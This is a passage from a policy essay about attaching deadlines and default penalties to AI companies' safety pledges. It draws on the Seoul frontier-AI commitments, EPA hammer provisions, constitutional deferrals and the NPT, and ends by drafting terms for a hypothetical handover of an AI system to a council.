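The right to sue is most useful if the company signs a contract with the council and pays the first years' money into the account before it builds the system. The contract would also have to bind anyone who later acquires the system. Otherwise, the company could sell it to a firm that had promised nothing. If the academies never appointed the council, or the council failed to agree, the company would still have the system and nobody would have forbidden it to do anything.

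## Deadlines and deferred decisions

The redrafted pledge sets no deadline for the five academies to appoint their council. Most AI pledges also lack deadlines, though a few have had them. Lawmakers have used deadlines in other areas for much longer, sometimes with a default consequence that takes effect if nobody acts in time.

### The Seoul frameworks

Sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. The only promise with a date was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

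Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy. The deadline therefore tested only the other 13 companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists who had published by December 2025, and an earlier METR list helps to separate the punctual companies from the late ones:

| Framework | Original signatories |
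|---|---|
| Published before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published by the Paris deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Draft by the deadline, final version later | xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Six of the 13 companies met the deadline, or seven if a draft counts. Wildeford reported from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 released their frameworks around the time of the summit. They could have published at any time in the previous eight months, so the deadline probably affected their timing. It is harder to tell whether they would have written frameworks without it, because European regulators were drafting similar requirements at the time.

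xAI then gave itself until 10 May to finish its draft. It missed that date, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, and published the final version in August. With no summit in May, xAI had less reason to hurry.

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments days before the deadline. Magic already had a policy, and Nvidia published one late. MiniMax and 01.AI still had none in December, when eight of the 20 signatories lacked a proper framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same count. Nobody had agreed on a penalty for missing the deadline, and the eight companies remained signatories.

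### Documents or substance

A week after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) graded the original 16 companies. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises this assessment in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as finding six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six falling short. Even a company that kept all its Seoul promises therefore got no better than a B−. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds in every framework, which is consistent with the low scores Stelling and colleagues later gave them.

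Cohere met the deadline with one of the least complete documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks 12 frameworks for nine features, and Cohere's has four. Cohere's framework describes how the company secures its models, but has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI also left out conditions for halting development, but included them for halting deployment. Cohere might reply that the Seoul text let companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk.

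The signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a stricter test from British government guidance, that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a threshold has been met. Before publishing its framework, a company could have shown five outside experts the same hypothetical test results and rewritten any threshold on which they disagreed. The deadline gave companies no reason to do this, because a vague framework counted as much as a precise one.

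Google had its framework in place on time but was slower to keep a promise that had no deadline. The signatories had agreed to be open about how they carried out their commitments. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google still hadn't published a model card, the usual summary of safety tests, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already in public use. A spokesperson had described the card as "forthcoming" a week earlier.

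The Seoul deadline also required companies to have a framework only on that day. They could change it later if they publicly explained why. By July 2026, according to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

Even a framework with little detail can become more useful later. Wildeford points out that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. If most developers have published a framework, an injured person could argue that a careful company would have had one. California also required large developers to follow their own frameworks, and by then several already had one that a court could interpret.

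### What the governments promised

The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union made their own promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They "plan to collaborate" with companies and academics to identify thresholds at which AI would pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government announced this as a new commitment.

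The ministers mentioned the same summit as the companies, but they promised much less. They could have met their commitment by holding meetings and hoping to have a proposal ready. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. The governments don't appear to have agreed on thresholds since. California's legislature wrote its own definition of catastrophic risk, while the European code leaves companies to set their own limits.

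Microsoft could publish a framework once its own managers agreed, whereas the ministers needed agreement among 27 governments, so it would be unfair to conclude that companies are simply more reliable than governments. But the ministers could have promised to publish a draft by a given day, with any disagreements marked, because that wouldn't have required a consensus.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, Britain's new Labour government also promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models, but gave no date. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate within the next year. By the end of that year, he had moved to another department and there was no bill. There was still none in September 2026.

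Kyle's remark was the only part of the promise with a date, so it is the only part that anyone can say the government failed to keep. The government can still say that it is seeking the appropriate legislation. It may have had good reasons to wait, since a law drafted in 2024 might have been a poor fit for the systems of 2026.

### Deadlines for US agencies

The US Congress often tells a federal agency to issue a rule by a certain date. Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell measured the effect of these deadlines in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), using the government's regular listings of rules in preparation. They found that the deadlines sped agencies up only modestly, and that agencies working to a deadline were more likely to skip the usual public comment on a draft.

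These comparisons could understate the effect of deadlines if Congress sets them mainly for rules it expects an agency to delay, or overstate it if Congress sets them for urgent rules the agency would have hurried anyway.

If an agency misses its deadline, someone affected can usually ask a court to order it to act. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that when a law leaves the content of a decision to an agency, a court can make the agency decide but can't tell it what to decide. An agency that dislikes a law can therefore meet the deadline with a weak rule.

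The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often missed its deadlines. In 1976, Congress gave it 18 months to write the main rules on hazardous waste, but it took until May 1980, despite a lawsuit to speed it up. According to a 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute, the agency had met only about 14 per cent of the deadlines in environmental laws.

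### The hammer

By 1984, Congress had lost patience with the EPA's delays, so it specified in a new hazardous waste law what would happen if the agency was late again. Lawyers call such clauses hammer provisions. The EPA had to set standards for treating each kind of waste before burial. If it didn't do so on time, the law would automatically restrict the burial of that waste.

The EPA had until November 1986 to set standards for solvents and dioxins, or burying them would be banned. The law divided a long list of other wastes into thirds, with standards due in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. If the EPA missed either of the first two deadlines for a waste, a "soft hammer" applied. Factories could still send the waste to a landfill that met stricter technical requirements, but only after certifying that they had no practical way to treat it. In May 1990, any listed waste that still had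 no standard would face a complete ban, the "hard hammer".

The EPA issued its solvent and dioxin rule on time. It didn't finish every waste in the first third by 1988, so the soft hammer applied to the rest. It had dealt with the whole list by the hard deadline of 8 May 1990. The agency had been two years late with its earlier rules, but it met the deadline that carried the worst consequence and missed the milder one only for some wastes.

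The hammer, a ban that took effect if the rule was late, worked by changing who gained from delay. Suppose a factory can bury a ton of waste untreated for $100 or treat it first for a total of $300. Without a hammer, the factory saves $200 on every ton it buries before the rule arrives, so it will lobby for more studies to delay the rule. If a late rule means a ban, and the factory's only other way to get rid of the waste costs $1,000 a ton, delay costs it $700 more per ton than treatment would, so it will press the agency to finish.

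In 1992, a federal appeals court struck down part of the 1990 rule because it let companies dilute some wastes that the law required them to treat. The EPA's haste may have contributed, but it's unclear whether more time would have prevented the mistake, since courts also strike down rules that weren't rushed. The agency also gave industry another three months before the last restrictions took effect, because there wasn't enough treatment capacity.

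A promise to hand over control of an AI system usually has the opposite default, because the company keeps the system if nobody acts.

### Constitutions that leave questions for later

People writing a constitution face a choice much like that of an AI company that would rather leave questions of value until after the transition to advanced AI. They may disagree about land, language or religion, and they know that later generations will understand some problems better. *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011), by the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg, examines clauses that leave such questions for the legislature to settle "by law". Deferring a question can save an agreement that would otherwise collapse, and it avoids writing a mistake into a text that is hard to amend, but the legislature may then never settle the question.

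Brazil's 1988 constitution provided for a tax on large fortunes and gave public employees a right to strike, but it left Congress to define the terms of the tax and the limits of the right, with no deadline for either. Congress still hadn't set the terms of the tax in 2025. After 19 years without a law on strikes by public employees, the supreme court applied the private-sector rules to them.

South Africa's constitution, which took effect on 4 February 1997, gave Parliament three years to pass laws on access to information and fair treatment by officials. If Parliament missed the deadline, the clauses calling for those laws would lapse, and courts would have to apply the constitutional rights without legislation. This gave a government that wanted some control over the limits of those rights good reason to act in time. The president signed the two laws on 2 and 3 February 2000, at the end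 of the three years.

Kenya's 2010 constitution set a more drastic default consequence. It listed dozens of laws that Parliament had to pass, with deadlines of up to five years. If Parliament missed a deadline and then ignored a court order, the chief justice had to advise the president to dissolve Parliament, and the president had to comply. Parliament passed most of the laws, some in a great hurry. But it never passed one to ensure that no more than two thirds of its members were of the same sex, which would have meant some of the men losing their seats.

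In September 2020, five years after that deadline, Chief Justice David Maraga advised President Uhuru Kenyatta to dissolve Parliament. A court suspended the advice, Kenyatta did nothing, and Parliament sat until the 2022 election. Unlike South Africa's default, which would have taken effect automatically, Kenya's required the president to remove his own allies from office.

Deferring a question looks worse when an AI company does it than when a legislature does, because voters can replace the legislature. A company that promises "deliberation" after the transition usually doesn't say who will deliberate, and it could itself decide when they start.

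### Two promises without dates

In 1955, a year after ruling that racially segregated schools were unconstitutional, the US Supreme Court ordered them to admit black children "with all deliberate speed". Federal judges supervised local school boards and had the power to judge compliance, but the order set no deadline, so they had little to hold a reluctant board to. In Nashville, they approved a plan that would have taken 12 years, desegregating one grade a year starting with the youngest pupils.

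In the 1963–64 school year, about 1.2 per cent of black children in the 11 states of the former Confederacy attended school with white children, according to *The Hollow Hope* by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg. By 1972–73, the share was above 90 per cent. Between those years, Congress let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and in 1969 the Supreme Court ordered districts to end segregation "at once". The threat of losing money and the court order both helped, so the figures can't show how much of the change came from setting a date.

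Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires member countries, including nuclear powers, to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that they must also conclude the disarmament negotiations, a stricter duty that endless talks would not meet. But the court set no deadline, so a government can still say that it hasn't concluded the talks yet.

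The world has far fewer nuclear warheads than it did in the 1980s, and the nuclear powers point to this as progress. None of the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes has given up its weapons. When the Marshall Islands took Britain, India and Pakistan to the International Court of Justice over the duty to negotiate disarmament, the judges dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether any of the three countries had breached it.

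The same treaty set a date for a deferred decision, requiring its members to hold a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. They met on schedule in 1995 and extended it indefinitely. Holding a conference is much easier than giving up nuclear weapons, so the date is only part of the reason they met on schedule. The extension also reduced the leverage of countries without nuclear weapons, since they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers made no progress.

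### Do dates just produce haste?

A company could object, with some justification, that a deadline makes people rush or pretend to finish instead of finishing well. Cohere's framework met the Seoul deadline but left out much of what makes a framework useful. US agencies consulted the public less when they had a deadline, and part of the EPA's 1990 rule was illegal.

Delay did not improve the results of the undated promises. Britain had produced no AI bill after more than two years, and Nashville did not use its extra time to design better schools. To defend an undated promise on grounds of quality, a company would need to point to the work it is doing in the meantime, which it could document in a progress report every six months.

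Deadlines seem to work better when they change what people are allowed to do from that date on. The companies that made pledges in Seoul could easily comply in name only because they had promised a document, and almost any document would do. By contrast, once a factory was no longer allowed to bury its solvents, it had to do something else with them.

Deadlines need the most care on questions of value, where haste is a serious danger. If a company promised that humanity would settle what it owes to animals and future generations by 2032, the answer would be bad, and perhaps permanent. A better deadline would set the day after which the company no longer makes decisions about the system alone, and leave everyone else as much time as they need.

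### Adding a date to the invented pledge

The company that promised to let humanity decide "once it is safe" has already replaced those words with a test, and has replaced "humanity" with a council of 15. It could now add a date and a default consequence:

> "The council will take control of this system on 1 January 2032, even if the system has not passed its safety tests, and may take as long as it likes over its decisions. If fewer than nine members are in place that day, we will serve only existing customers and do no research with the system until nine are. If that takes more than a year, we will switch the system off. A bank already holds a tenth of our shares and will give them to Unicef if a court finds that we broke this promise."

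If the council isn't ready, the company now loses new customers and its own use of the system, so it has reason to keep urging the academies to appoint members. Each of the five academies chooses three members, and the council could still go ahead if two academies refused to take part. Three could block it by refusing, and a government that wanted the system switched off might pressure them to do so.

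The handover goes ahead even if the system is unsafe, so the company can't delay it by failing its own tests. The council would control how people use the system, and could forbid every use until the test results improved. The company could still move its customers to a new system in December 2031, so the promise would also have to cover any successor.

Switching the system off is the hard hammer, but people may doubt it would happen. By 2033, hospitals and power companies could depend on the system, and a government might forbid the company to turn it off. The company might count on that, much as Kenya's members of Parliament could count on the president. The restriction on new customers and research is milder and takes effect first, so it may be more effective.

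The shares help with a problem in the earlier model, where a company that had won the race no longer lost much by breaking its word. A tenth of a company worth $500 billion is $50 billion. If control of advanced AI makes the company worth $10 trillion, the same shares are worth $1 trillion, so the penalty grows with the temptation. A company that valued its control at more than a tenth of its worth might still break its word and lose the shares.
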